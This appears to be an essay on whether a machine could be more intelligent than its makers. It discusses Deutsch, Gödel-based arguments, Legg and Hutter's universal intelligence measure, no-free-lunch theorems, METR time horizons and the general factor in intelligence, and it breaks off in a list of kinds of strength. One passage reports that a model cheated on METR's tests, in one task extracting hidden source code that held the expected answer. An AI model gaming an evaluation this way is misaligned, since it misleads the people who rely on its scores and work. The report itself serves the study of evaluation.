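Turing's equation leaves out how long U takes. Deutsch raised this difficulty himself, with the example of the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns home. He said there are many such problems that people could not solve in the age of the universe.

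With 20 cities there are 19!/2 routes, or about 6 × 10^16. A computer that checks a million routes a second needs about 1,900 years, and one that is 1,000 times faster needs about two years. But a method that mathematicians published in 1962 builds up the best route from the best partial routes. It takes about 400 million steps, so the slower computer, at a million steps a second, finishes in about seven minutes. As in Ashby's problem with 1,000 components, the method matters far more than the computer's speed. Deutsch would count the method as something learned, and here he would be right, since people discovered it.

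A thousandfold gain in speed is still a large advantage for a mind that already has good methods. A mind 1,000 times faster than a person's does a year's thinking in under nine hours. The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, estimated that such a machine could take a college course in 10 minutes, write a well-researched book in two or three hours, and produce a person's lifetime of intellectual work in a couple of weeks. He also thought it could read an average book in one second, but a person reading 80,000 words at 250 a minute takes over five hours, so the machine would need about 19 seconds. Hall wanted to keep speed separate from the ability to learn, but he admitted that it is hard not to consider such a machine strictly more powerful than a human.

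Deutsch's view allows for all of this, because he would say the machine differs from a person only in speed. But a crane differs from a person in much the same way. With enough pulleys, rope and time, a man can lift whatever a crane can. Ignoring friction, a man working at 75 watts needs over three and a half hours to raise a 10-tonne block by 10 metres, while a crane working at 75 kilowatts needs 13 seconds. Everyone would still call the crane stronger. Someone who grants the difference in speed has therefore granted most of what the argument from strength requires. Deutsch's argument, if it works, rules out only what Bostrom called quality superintelligence.

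Deutsch can still say that the makers need not stay behind, because they can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. Patel doubted that anyone could expand brains so easily. At present, a person with a fast computer can only read its output at normal human speed, so the computer speeds up his calculations but not the rest of his thinking. The machine would stay ahead at least until somebody invented a much closer connection between brains and computers.

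### From computing to explaining

Universal hardware can run any program, but it does not supply the program. A 1980s home computer is universal if someone keeps giving it more memory, but it will never invent general relativity unless someone loads a program that can. Deutsch accepts this, and guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone could make the necessary intricate changes to its neurons.

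That guess creates a problem for his view. If ape brains can run a human mind, then the gap between apes and people is mostly in software. The universality of computation did not prevent that gap, so it cannot rule out a similar gap between people and a higher kind of mind. His argument therefore depends on the fifth step, that people can create and understand any explanation.

Deutsch presents this step as a conjecture. He thinks the ability to explain things comes all at once, in a "jump to universality", and compares it with other jumps, such as the one in how people write numbers. Some ancient systems ran out of symbols for large numbers, but once people let a digit's value depend on its position, ten digits were enough to write every whole number. Similarly, he thinks a small change in our ancestors' minds made them able to explain anything explicable. He tentatively assumes that any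 true artificial intelligence would be a person in the same sense.

The example of numerals also shows how the conjecture could fail. Ten digits are enough to write every whole number, but writing one third requires a further convention, and no finite string of digits gives the square root of 2 exactly. A system can be universal for one range and still be limited in a wider one. People may likewise be able to produce every explanation of the kind they can recognise, and be unaware of other kinds.

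Deutsch replies in the book that if Rees means human brains lack speed or memory, computers can help. If Rees means anything else, Deutsch says, he is claiming that the world can't be explained, which is no better than appealing to the supernatural. But Rees's aliens would be able to explain it. Deutsch is right that nobody should account for a puzzling fact by saying that only a superior mind could understand it, because one could say that about anything. That isn't much of a reason, though, to think that no superior mind is possible.

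A further doubt is that an explanation might be too long for anyone to hold in mind. Deutsch's best answer is in *The Theory of Everything*, the first chapter of his earlier book *The Fabric of Reality*. He argues that astrophysicists understand the planets' motions without memorising the observations, because one fairly simple theory covers them all. That accounts for how people can understand large numbers of facts, but it doesn't show that every good theory is simple. In 1976, mathematicians proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check nearly two thousand cases. People understand the strategy of that proof, but nobody has followed all of it unaided.

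Patel told Deutsch that over a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level of a literacy survey, where people struggle to total a bank deposit slip, and asked whether those adults could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch said they could learn such things. He attributed the differences between people to culture and interests, except in people with brain damage. He compared these adults to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want to enough to learn it. This explanation is possible but hard to test, because anyone who fails to learn something may not have wanted to enough.

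His view allows for people to differ greatly in what they achieve. In the Oxford Martin School essay, he wrote that one exceptionally creative person can be thousands of times as productive as most people. If two minds of the same kind can differ that much, a machine could be of the same kind as its makers and still achieve far more than they do. A sympathetic reviewer on the website Fourmilab goes further and includes "intellectually transcendent" descendants among the tools with which people might explain everything. On that reading, the claim that people can explain everything does not rule out a superior machine, although it was supposed to.

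### Hall on learning without limit

Hall called a mind universal if it can learn and improve itself without limit. He began with the evidence that no such mind exists. Animals learn only up to a clear limit, and programs meant to improve themselves had always stopped improving at a disappointing level. Inductive bias is a general reason to expect such limits, because it speeds up learning but narrows what a system can learn.

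Hall argued in favour of universality by pointing out that evolution did not stop at single-celled life, but the scientific community impressed him most. Individual scientists forget things, become set in their ways and die, but the community continues. Its members have different biases, so when one person's assumptions do not fit a problem, somebody else's eventually may. Hall saw no upper bound on what science could learn and concluded that universality is possible.

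A few centuries of progress do not show that there is no upper bound, because a community far below its limit would also make progress. Hall's argument is still a better reason for optimism than one person's feeling that he could learn anything, since scientists have repeatedly abandoned ideas that seemed obvious to everyone, such as the idea that the ground does not move.

Hall was less sure about individuals. He thought the average person might fall just below universality, and that Newton and Einstein might have seen things that ordinary people could not see however long they took. As evidence, he said that research scientists need an IQ of about 140, and that this fits the roughly 1 per cent of people who become scientists or engineers. The match is poor, because on the usual scale only about 0.4 per cent of people score that high.

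Hall concluded that if human intelligence is universal, machines will "differ quantitatively and not qualitatively" from people. But his argument supports this mainly for people as a community. He also thought that anyone who could build one machine with human-level intelligence could build one that emulates the whole scientific community. That machine would be universal even if none of its makers was, and in that case it would be higher in kind than each of them, though not than all of them together.

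### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The second argument for this view comes from logic. A formal system, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* defines it, is roughly a set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. In 1931, the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that can do simple arithmetic leaves some truth of arithmetic unproved. (The axioms must be ones that a mechanical procedure could list.)

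Gödel gave formulas and proofs code numbers, so that a statement about numbers could also be a statement about proofs. For any such system S, he could then construct a sentence G that is true exactly when S does not prove it:

G ↔ S does not prove G

If S proved G, it could also prove that G is provable in S, which amounts to the opposite of G. S would then be inconsistent. So if S is consistent, it doesn't prove G, and G is true.

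In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), Lucas argued that a machine is a formal system in physical form, and that if it is consistent and can do arithmetic, there is a sentence that the machine cannot prove but people can see is true. Engineers could add that sentence to the machine's axioms, but there would then be another sentence that the improved machine could not prove. Even a machine with a rule for adding such sentences endlessly would miss one. Lucas concluded that no machine can do everything a mind can.

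Penrose revived the argument in two books, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). According to Plus Magazine's review of the second book, he held that mathematicians reach some conclusions by an insight that is in principle beyond computation. *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (Chalmers 1995) finds two separate arguments in that book, and Chalmers thought the neglected one more interesting. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* sets out the neglected argument. Suppose that a system F captures all my reasoning. Let F′ be F together with the assumption that I am F. I know that my reasoning is sound, so F′ is sound, and I can see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But F′ cannot prove that sentence, although if I am F, F′ contains nothing beyond my own reasoning. So no such F exists.

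Even if Lucas is right, his argument does little to weaken the argument from strength. He wrote that the question was whether minds and machines are the same, not which is superior. He granted that machines are already better in some respects, and that the question they cannot answer is "rather niggling, even trivial". So his argument rules out only a machine that is at least as good as people at every task. A machine could surpass every scientist, novelist and general and still be unable to prove one sentence of arithmetic about itself, and most people would call that machine more intelligent than they are.

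Lucas also accepted that a sufficiently complex construction might begin to have "a mind of its own" and answer Gödel's question correctly. He would then stop calling it a machine and say that its builder had created a mind. This is a decision about what to call it, and people could still have built something more intelligent than themselves out of valves and relays.

### Replies to Lucas and Penrose

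Most critics attack the claim that people can see that G is true. Gödel's theorem shows only that G is true if S is consistent, and a system of ordinary strength can prove that conditional statement too. To go further than the machine, a person has to know that the machine is consistent. Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. So if people are consistent systems of this kind, they cannot prove their own consistency either.

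Mathematicians' record does not show that they are consistent. The computer scientist Drew McDermott, whom the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, pointed out that Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and that nobody found the mistake until 1890. Lucas replied that people's inconsistencies are mistakes, which they withdraw when they notice them. Penrose similarly set aside correctable errors and relied on what mathematicians regard as unassailably true. But a machine could also withdraw its mistakes, and the basic assumptions of set theory seemed obvious to mathematicians until they turned out to contradict each other. Lucas said that people have to assume their own consistency in order to think at all. Perhaps they do, but that would not mean they know they are consistent, and engineers could also make a machine assume that arithmetic is consistent.

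Another objection, from the philosopher Paul Benacerraf, is that someone has to understand a system in detail to construct its Gödel sentence. If the mind is a formal system, it may be so complicated that nobody could ever write down its Gödel sentence, let alone see that it is true. Lucas answered that other mathematicians and computers could help. If they did, it would be less clear that one human mind had beaten the machine.

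People also have blind spots of this kind. *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), C. H. Whiteley's reply to Lucas, calls Lucas's argument "a kind of logical conjuring-trick" and offers the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself, so everyone else can see that it is true, but he cannot consistently say so. This does not show that Lucas is less intelligent than everyone else, and a machine's failure with its own sentence is equally poor evidence that the machine is less intelligent than a person.

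In *Gödel and the nature of the mind*, the logician Wesley Wrigley likewise argues that the theorems do not rule out that the mind is a computer. Gödel himself concluded in a 1951 lecture that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or some problems about whole-number equations are absolutely unsolvable. The theorems do not show which of these is true, although Lucas thought that Gödel privately favoured the first.

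### Whether the mind is a computation

Deutsch's argument requires the mind to be a computation, while Lucas and Penrose's requires that it not be, so nobody can use both. Penrose proposed that consciousness depends on quantum processes in microtubules, tiny structures inside cells, and on physics that no computer could imitate. Deutsch wrote in the Oxford Martin School essay that he and most researchers in quantum computation find this kind of explanation for the brain's abilities implausible. His view is also compatible with the second half of Gödel's either/or. He told Patel that if the laws of physics contained a function nobody could compute, physicists could still write it down and understand its properties.

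If Penrose is right, Deutsch's reason for putting people at the top no longer holds. Turing showed in 1939 how to define machines that solve problems no computer can, and that each of these machines has harder problems it cannot solve, in a series without end. A mind that went beyond computation would be above every computer, but other minds might be above it. Engineers might also learn to build devices that use the same physics as the brain. If Penrose is wrong, a computer can in principle do whatever a brain does, and only Deutsch's conjecture that people can explain everything is left to rule out a higher kind of mind.

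## What it would mean for one mind to exceed another

An engineer can say how much stronger an engine is than a horse. To say how much more intelligent a machine is than its makers, people would need a suitable scale, and scales differ in the comparisons they allow.

An ordinal scale gives only an order, like the finishing places in a race, which rank the runners but don't show how far apart they were. An interval scale, such as Celsius, has equal steps but an arbitrary zero. The step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. A ratio scale, such as weight, has equal steps and a true zero, so a load of 10 kilograms is twice as heavy as a load of 5, even if both are weighed in pounds.

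Force and power are both measured on ratio scales. James Watt's customers wanted to know how many horses an engine would replace. He estimated that a horse could do 33,000 foot-pounds of work a minute, enough to raise 330 pounds by 100 feet. An engine that raises 3,300 pounds by 100 feet in a minute has ten horsepower. Watt's figure was probably too high for the average horse, but anyone who doubted it could test a horse and an engine the same way, by weighing the load and timing the lift.

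An IQ score is based on how a person ranks against other people. Test publishers give a test to a large sample of people, rank the results, and turn each rank into a score so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation (a measure of spread) is usually 15. An IQ of 130 means that someone did better than about 98 per cent of people, but it does not measure the size of the difference in any unit of thinking.

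Ashby got "an I.Q of a million" by multiplying an average IQ of 100 by 10,000, his workman's gain in power. The result means nothing, because the average is set at 100 only by convention. If test publishers had set it at 0, the same multiplication would have given 0. Read as a rank, an IQ of a million is about 67,000 standard deviations above the average. On a normal curve, the odds of scoring that high are one in a number about 965 million digits long. The earliest IQs were ratios of a child's mental age to actual age. By that definition, a 20-year-old with an IQ of a million would have to perform like an average person aged 200,000.

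The same convention weakens Ashby's evidence that human intellect is bounded. He was struck that nobody had an IQ over 200, but on a normal curve with a standard deviation of 15, only about one person in 76 billion would score that high. Such scores are absent mostly because of how publishers construct the scale.

Ashby already had a better unit, the bit. Selection measured in bits is on a ratio scale, because zero bits means no selection and 20 bits is twice as much as 10. But a garden sieve, which isn't intelligent, also scores extremely high on this measure.

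### Dominance and weighting

People can sometimes rank two minds without a common unit. An ability profile lists how well a mind or machine does on each of many kinds of task. One profile dominates another if it is at least as good on every task and better on at least one. Suppose three candidates take tests in arithmetic, languages and drawing, each marked out of ten, and an employer combines the marks using one of two sets of weights.

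| Candidate | Arithmetic | Languages | Drawing | Total with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 5 | 6.1 | 4.7 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 5 | 5.4 | 6.2 |
| C | 10 | 9 | 6 | 8.9 | 8.7 |

C dominates both A and B, so it comes first under any weights. Neither A nor B dominates the other, so their order depends on the weights. A ranks above B if arithmetic has more than 1.2 times the weight of languages, and below B if it has less. An employer who wants an accountant can be right to prefer A, and one who wants an interpreter can be right to prefer B.

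Dominance also depends only on how each test ranks those who take it, whereas a weighted total needs some reason to treat a mark in one test as worth a mark in another. If the language examiner marks out of 20 and doubles everyone's score, B overtakes A under the first set of weights, by 7.8 to 6.7, although nobody's ability has changed. C still dominates both. Felten's claim that any major-league player is better than he is at centre field is secure because it relies on dominance.

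However, dominance is rare among profiles with many unrelated abilities. Suppose that someone draws two profiles at random, that the n abilities in them are independent, and that there are no ties. The first profile is better on all n with a chance of 1 in 2^n, and so is the second. The chance that one of them dominates the other is therefore

2 × 2^(−n) = 2^(1−n)

This is 1 in 4 for three abilities, 1 in 512 for ten, and 1 in 524,288 for twenty.

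People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which makes it more common for one person to be better than another at everything. A machine and its makers may also be unevenly matched, but even a large advantage may not make the machine better at everything. A machine with a 99 per cent chance of being better at each of ten independent tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of being better at all ten. With a hundred tasks, the chance falls to 37 per cent, so the more finely people divide the abilities, the more likely they are to find one at which the machine is not better.

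A leading AI system may not be better than its rivals at everything, let alone better than people at everything. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score, 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Astra also set a record of 170 on the mathematical benchmarks, but on software engineering it scored 164 to Fable's 167. Someone who wanted a model only for programming could reasonably have ranked Fable first.

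### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a way to give every possible agent a single score. They collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and found that most concerned an individual's success at reaching goals in surroundings he does not fully know. Their own working definition is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In symbols,

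Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
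- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, on some chosen universal computer called the reference machine.
- Υ(π), the sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

One of their examples of an environment is a game in which someone tosses two coins and the player guesses the number of heads, keeping the coins if the guess is correct. With fair coins, the best guess is always one head, which is right half the time. But if each coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time, two heads is right 64 per cent of the time and one head only 32 per cent. An agent that keeps count of the results and changes its guess accordingly will do well with both pairs of coins, so it will have a higher total than one that always guesses one head.

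The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit in its description. An environment that takes 20 bits to describe has about a thousandth of the weight of one that takes 10. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the rule that simpler explanations are preferable. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four terms, but gives 58 for the fifth. Testers count 10 as the intelligent answer because the rule behind it is simpler.

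Which agent does better can also depend on how long we wait before judging. One agent may quickly find a way to get 0.9 in every round. Another may explore for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then get 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds, the first has 90 and the second only 36, but the second catches up at round 640 and leads after that. Legg and Hutter cap each environment's total reward at 1, so how much early rewards count depends on the environment.

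The resulting order is sensible in simple cases. An agent that acts at random scores low. Deep Blue also scores very low, because it could only play chess, which has a small weight. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have been rewarded scores higher than Deep Blue. A learner that remembers its last two moves scores higher still, because it can discover, for instance, that an environment rewards alternating between up and down. AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer could run, scores highest. It always takes the action with the highest expected reward over all environments, given what it has seen. Legg and Hutter did not know where people would rank, and suggested that some learning programs might not be far behind them, because the human brain is specialised for human senses.

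If the definition is sound, it answers the objection that intelligence cannot be a single quantity, because Υ ranks any two agents. But nobody can calculate an agent's Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried to turn the definition into a practical test and conceded that this was not straightforward.

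Some critics also doubt the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects using Occam's razor to justify the formula. Legg and Hutter gave an example in which a sensible guess turns out badly. A man lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or no?" about each. A player who says yes gets the note. After twelve rounds, any intelligent player will say yes again, but the man plans to shoot anyone who says yes in round 13. A dim player who missed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter concluded that intelligence means doing what is likely to succeed, given the evidence. That is reasonable, but what is likely depends on which environments are common, and the formula's weights are an assumption about that.

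### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. Legg and Hutter thought this mattered little, because changing the reference machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes the new machine imitate the old one. A difference of 20 bits is trivial for a string of a million digits, but the weight of an environment is 2^(−K), so the same difference changes the weight by a factor of about a million.

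In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that this makes the score almost arbitrary. (Hutter co-wrote both papers.) Any agent, however good, must start with some action, such as going left. They describe an environment in which an agent that goes left first never gets any reward, while any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99 per cent of the weight and divides the remaining 1 per cent among all environments as before. The agent now scores at most 0.01, and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. The new machine need not look very strange, since the old programs only have to be about 7 bits longer on it.

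This works even against AIXI. A similar construction can put any agent that a computer could run close to the top, including one that does nothing. It gives most of the weight to an environment that penalises every departure from what the favoured agent would do. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is entirely subjective.

A defender can reply that nobody would choose such a machine in good faith. Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory account of a natural one. In 2010, Markus Müller looked for one by asking how easily universal machines imitate each other, and proved that his method gives no answer. Another proposal is to allow only machines that need a short program to imitate some standard machine, but somebody still has to choose the standard machine.

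The choice of universal Turing machine matters much less for pure prediction. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), explains that changing the machine changes the number of wrong predictions only by a constant. A predictor sees the right answer each time and can correct itself, but an agent that wrongly believes a door leads to disaster may never open it and discover the mistake.

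Legg and Hutter's formula has the same difficulty as the choice between candidates A and B, because someone still has to set the weights, now for infinitely many environments instead of three tests.

Dominance avoids weights, but Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates any other if the list includes every environment that a computer could simulate. Whenever two agents make different choices that affect their rewards, some environment on the list rewards one choice forever and punishes the other. For example, a computer could simulate a world that rewards people only for answering that 2 + 2 is 5. A program that always answers 5 would do better there than a mathematician who answers 4. Anyone who claims that a machine could dominate people, or that people dominate lizards, has to leave such worlds off the list.

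### No free lunch

In the 1990s, David Wolpert and William Macready developed the no-free-lunch theorems, which state that if every possible problem is equally likely, all methods of search or learning do equally well on average.

For example, suppose a learner has seen the sun rise on three mornings and has to predict the next two. If every sequence of light and dark mornings is equally likely, the next two mornings can go four equally likely ways. A learner who predicts two sunrises gets both right in one case, one right in two cases, and neither right in the last, for an average of one. A learner who predicts two dark mornings also averages one. As *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out, the theorem's assumption implies that what a learner has seen is no evidence about what it has not seen.

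In a 2017 essay, later republished in The Intrinsic Perspective, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel used the theorems to argue against the possibility of superintelligence. He asked readers to imagine a "superorganism" that is fitter in every environment than the best creature living there. It would have to withstand heat better than the bacteria of deep-sea vents, reproduce faster than any bacterium, and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Hoel said that people can define such an organism but nobody could build it, and he thought the same of a superintelligence. He argued that no single brain or network could play perfect Go, instantly pick out two matching pixels on a screen, bluff at poker, tell a funny story, and also plan world domination.

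Hoel knew that the theorems count all possible problems equally, however unlikely, so he relied on a looser principle, that improving a mind for some problems makes it worse at others. His evidence included a study by the AI and games researcher Julian Togelius, in which no simple game-playing program did well across a range of games. Hoel also predicted that specialists would outcompete any generalist.

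The main reply is that the real world does not draw its problems uniformly. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share a great deal of structure, and that neural networks are well suited to it. In a uniform draw, structure is very rare. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length can come from a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string. So the theorems average over a vast number of problems that are pure noise, on which no method could do better than chance. A method can beat other methods on every problem that anyone will ever meet and do worse only in worlds where the past does not help predict the future.

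This reply doesn't refute Hoel's looser principle, because trade-offs also occur among real problems. But a reader of his essay answered that the theorems "don't stop humans being better than lizards at a huge variety of problems". The reader wrote that there may be a boundary beyond which any gain in one ability requires a loss in another, and that people could be a long way from it. Similarly, the speed of light limits how fast any machine can go, but machines can be much faster than people without coming near it. Candidates A and B seem to show a trade-off between arithmetic and languages, but C does better at both.

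Like Goldfeder and colleagues, Hoel compares a generalist with the best specialists. But a machine only has to beat people to be more intelligent than they are. Since 2017, he has conceded that single systems do very well at several tasks, and has said he expects human-level "general" AI in his lifetime. He still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

### Hours of human work

If no ideal measure is available, people might at least find a practical unit, as Watt did. The best-known candidate is the time horizon, a measure from METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to a model. Models usually succeed less often as the tasks get longer, so METR fits a curve to the results, roughly

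p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and b is how steeply the model's success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the length at which the chance is one half. A horizon of two hours does not mean that the model works for two hours, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains. It means that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person two hours.

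*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) lists time horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

Hours are on a ratio scale, so the last of these horizons is four times the one before, but the model is not necessarily four times as intelligent, because a task can be long without being difficult. Adding up a million numbers by hand at ten seconds each would take a person nearly four months without sleep, and an ordinary computer can do it almost at once. If the test tasks were all sums, that computer's horizon would be enormous. The unit is also less independent than Watt's. He could measure the horse and the engine separately, by weight and height, whereas METR measures machines by how long people take. A person can spend a year solving one problem and still fail at another that takes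 a colleague ten minutes, so there is no particular horizon at which a machine becomes better than a person.

A horizon also depends on how often the model has to succeed. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success, but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. Extrapolating from these two figures along METR's kind of curve gives a horizon of about 2 minutes at 95 per cent. This estimate supports the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's complaint that 50 per cent is a low bar. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus adds that the horizon covers software tasks, not general intelligence. He doubts that a model with a horizon of 16 hours could watch a new two-hour film and discuss the plot sensibly.

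The estimates are also imprecise. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours. The model could do some of the hardest tasks in the set, so there were too few failures to estimate the upper limit precisely. In June 2026, METR (2026) got three very different results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

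| How METR treated the cheating | Horizon | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR does not regard any of these as a robust measurement. Better data would narrow the ranges but would not settle how to count the cheating. Finding a flaw in a test takes skill, so someone measuring the model's ability might give it some credit for that, but an employer who needs the work done would not.

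The choice of tasks is another problem. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic because a program can score them and none involves working with or against other agents. He also thinks the sample of people is too small and too close to METR's own circle. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the benchmark with figures from inside OpenAI and Google and finds that models manage only much shorter tasks in real research work. The companies' figures are probably a better guide to how useful the models are to an employer, because many real tasks are hard to specify or check, but they depend on what the companies choose to publish.

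METR revised its tasks in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, says that the best models can now do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can do doubles every 3.6 months. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports weaker results where success is harder to check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's own researchers judged the test designs, so that result depends partly on their taste, though it is hard to test judgement without relying on someone's.

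## Whether different mental abilities rise together

If all of a machine's abilities rose together, a single figure such as METR's time horizon would be a fair summary of them, and a machine well ahead of people at software would probably be ahead of them at most other tasks too. If abilities are largely separate, success at software is a poor guide to performance on other tasks.

### The general factor in people

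Psychologists use correlation to measure how closely people's scores on different mental tests go together. A correlation is 1 when two sets of scores rise exactly in step, 0 when they are unrelated, and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between human mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50.

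Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single general factor, g, lies behind all the scores. In his model, a person's score on test i is

x_i = λ_i g + s_i

where λ_i, the loading, is how strongly the test depends on g, and s_i covers chance and any skill that only this test needs. With scores in standard units, the correlation between tests i and j is λ_i λ_j, and g accounts for λ_i² of the variance (the spread of scores) in test i. Suppose that vocabulary has a loading of 0.8, arithmetic 0.7 and mental rotation of shapes 0.6. The three correlations are then 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42, and g accounts for 64, 49 and 36 per cent of the variance, or about half on average.

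Researchers work backwards from the correlations, using a computer to find the loadings that reproduce them most closely. In people, the largest factor usually accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variance. Spearman's version was too simple because tests still correlate after researchers allow for g, so later psychologists added smaller factors for groups of similar tests.

Correlations of this size leave plenty of room for exceptions. If scores follow a normal curve and two tests have a correlation of 0.5, whichever of two people does better on one test has a two-in-three chance of doing better on the other. With n tests that all correlate at 0.5, the chance that one of two randomly chosen people beats the other on every test is

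2 / (n + 1)

In about 18 per cent of pairs of people, one person outscores the other on all ten tests, compared with 1 in 512 if the abilities were independent. In most pairs, the weaker person still does better on at least one test.

### What produces the correlations

Critics accept the correlations but doubt that a single ability causes them. *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), a long essay by a statistician, makes the fullest case. It points out that any set of positively correlated measurements has a general factor, as a matter of algebra. In one simulation, a computer gave five imaginary tests random positive correlations. Over a thousand runs, one factor accounted for 47 per cent of the variance on average, much as in real intelligence tests. Cars also have a general factor, roughly size, which rises with price, weight, horsepower and number of passengers, and falls with fuel economy.

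The essay also revives a model that the psychologist Godfrey Thomson published in 1916, in which the mind has many small, independent abilities and each test draws on some of them. If two tests each add up 100 equally important abilities and have 50 in common, their scores will correlate at 0.5. The essay's version had 11 tests and 2,766 independent abilities, only three of which contributed to every test. In the first run, a single factor accounted for 48 per cent of the variance, although the average over a thousand runs was 29 per cent. Hanson's suggestion that mental tasks share brain modules is much the same idea.

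Another explanation is that separate abilities help each other to grow. A child with a large vocabulary finds reading easier, for example, and reading enlarges the child's vocabulary. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, call this mutualism, and show that it can produce positive correlations without any general ability. In their model, ability i settles at

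x_i = K_i + Σ m_ij x_j, summed over the other abilities j

where K_i is the level the ability would reach by itself, and m_ij is how much ability j helps it. Take two abilities that would reach 10 and 6 separately, and let each add a quarter of its own level to the other. They settle at about 12.3 and 9.1. If K_1 and K_2 vary independently from person to person, and equally widely, the correlation between the two final abilities is 2m/(1 + m²). With m at a quarter, this is 0.47, which is close to the human average.

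The psychologist Arthur Jensen, a prominent defender of g, argued in *g* (Jensen, 1986) that quite different sets of tests give nearly the same general factor, as long as each set is large and varied. This is good evidence that g does not depend on a few peculiar tests. It is weaker evidence that g has a single cause, because in Thomson's model two large sets of tests would also draw on most of the same small abilities.

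Which explanation is right hardly matters for ranking people, because the positive correlations are an empirical finding that holds under all of them. But the explanations have different implications for deliberately improving one ability. If there is a common cause, improving it raises every score. Under mutualism, improving one ability raises the others a little. In the example above, raising K_1 by 1 raises the second ability by about 0.27. In Thomson's model, scores rise only on the tests that use the improved ability. The existence of a general factor therefore doesn't show that engineers would find the kind of knob Hanson doubted.

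Tests can all correlate positively and still need more than one number to describe them. A contributor to Cato Unbound (2007) argued that they can need any number of dimensions. For example, two tests of words and two of shapes might have correlations of 0.8 within each pair and 0.3 between the pairs. The best single summary would capture 60 per cent of the variance, but the difference between words and shapes would account for another 30 per cent. A person could lead on one pair and be mediocre on the other.

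### Kinds of strength

The argument from strength assumes that strength, at least, is one quantity. Researchers have put this to the test in people with the same statistical methods. Fleishman, Kremer and Shoup (1961), in *The Dimensions of Physical Fitness*, gave 30 tests of strength to 201 recruits at a United States Navy training centre. They concluded that there was no general strength factor and described four kinds of strength instead:

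- Static strength is the greatest force a person can exert against an object, as in gripping or pulling.
- Dynamic strength is the ability to move or hold up one's own body for a long time or over and over, as in chin-ups.
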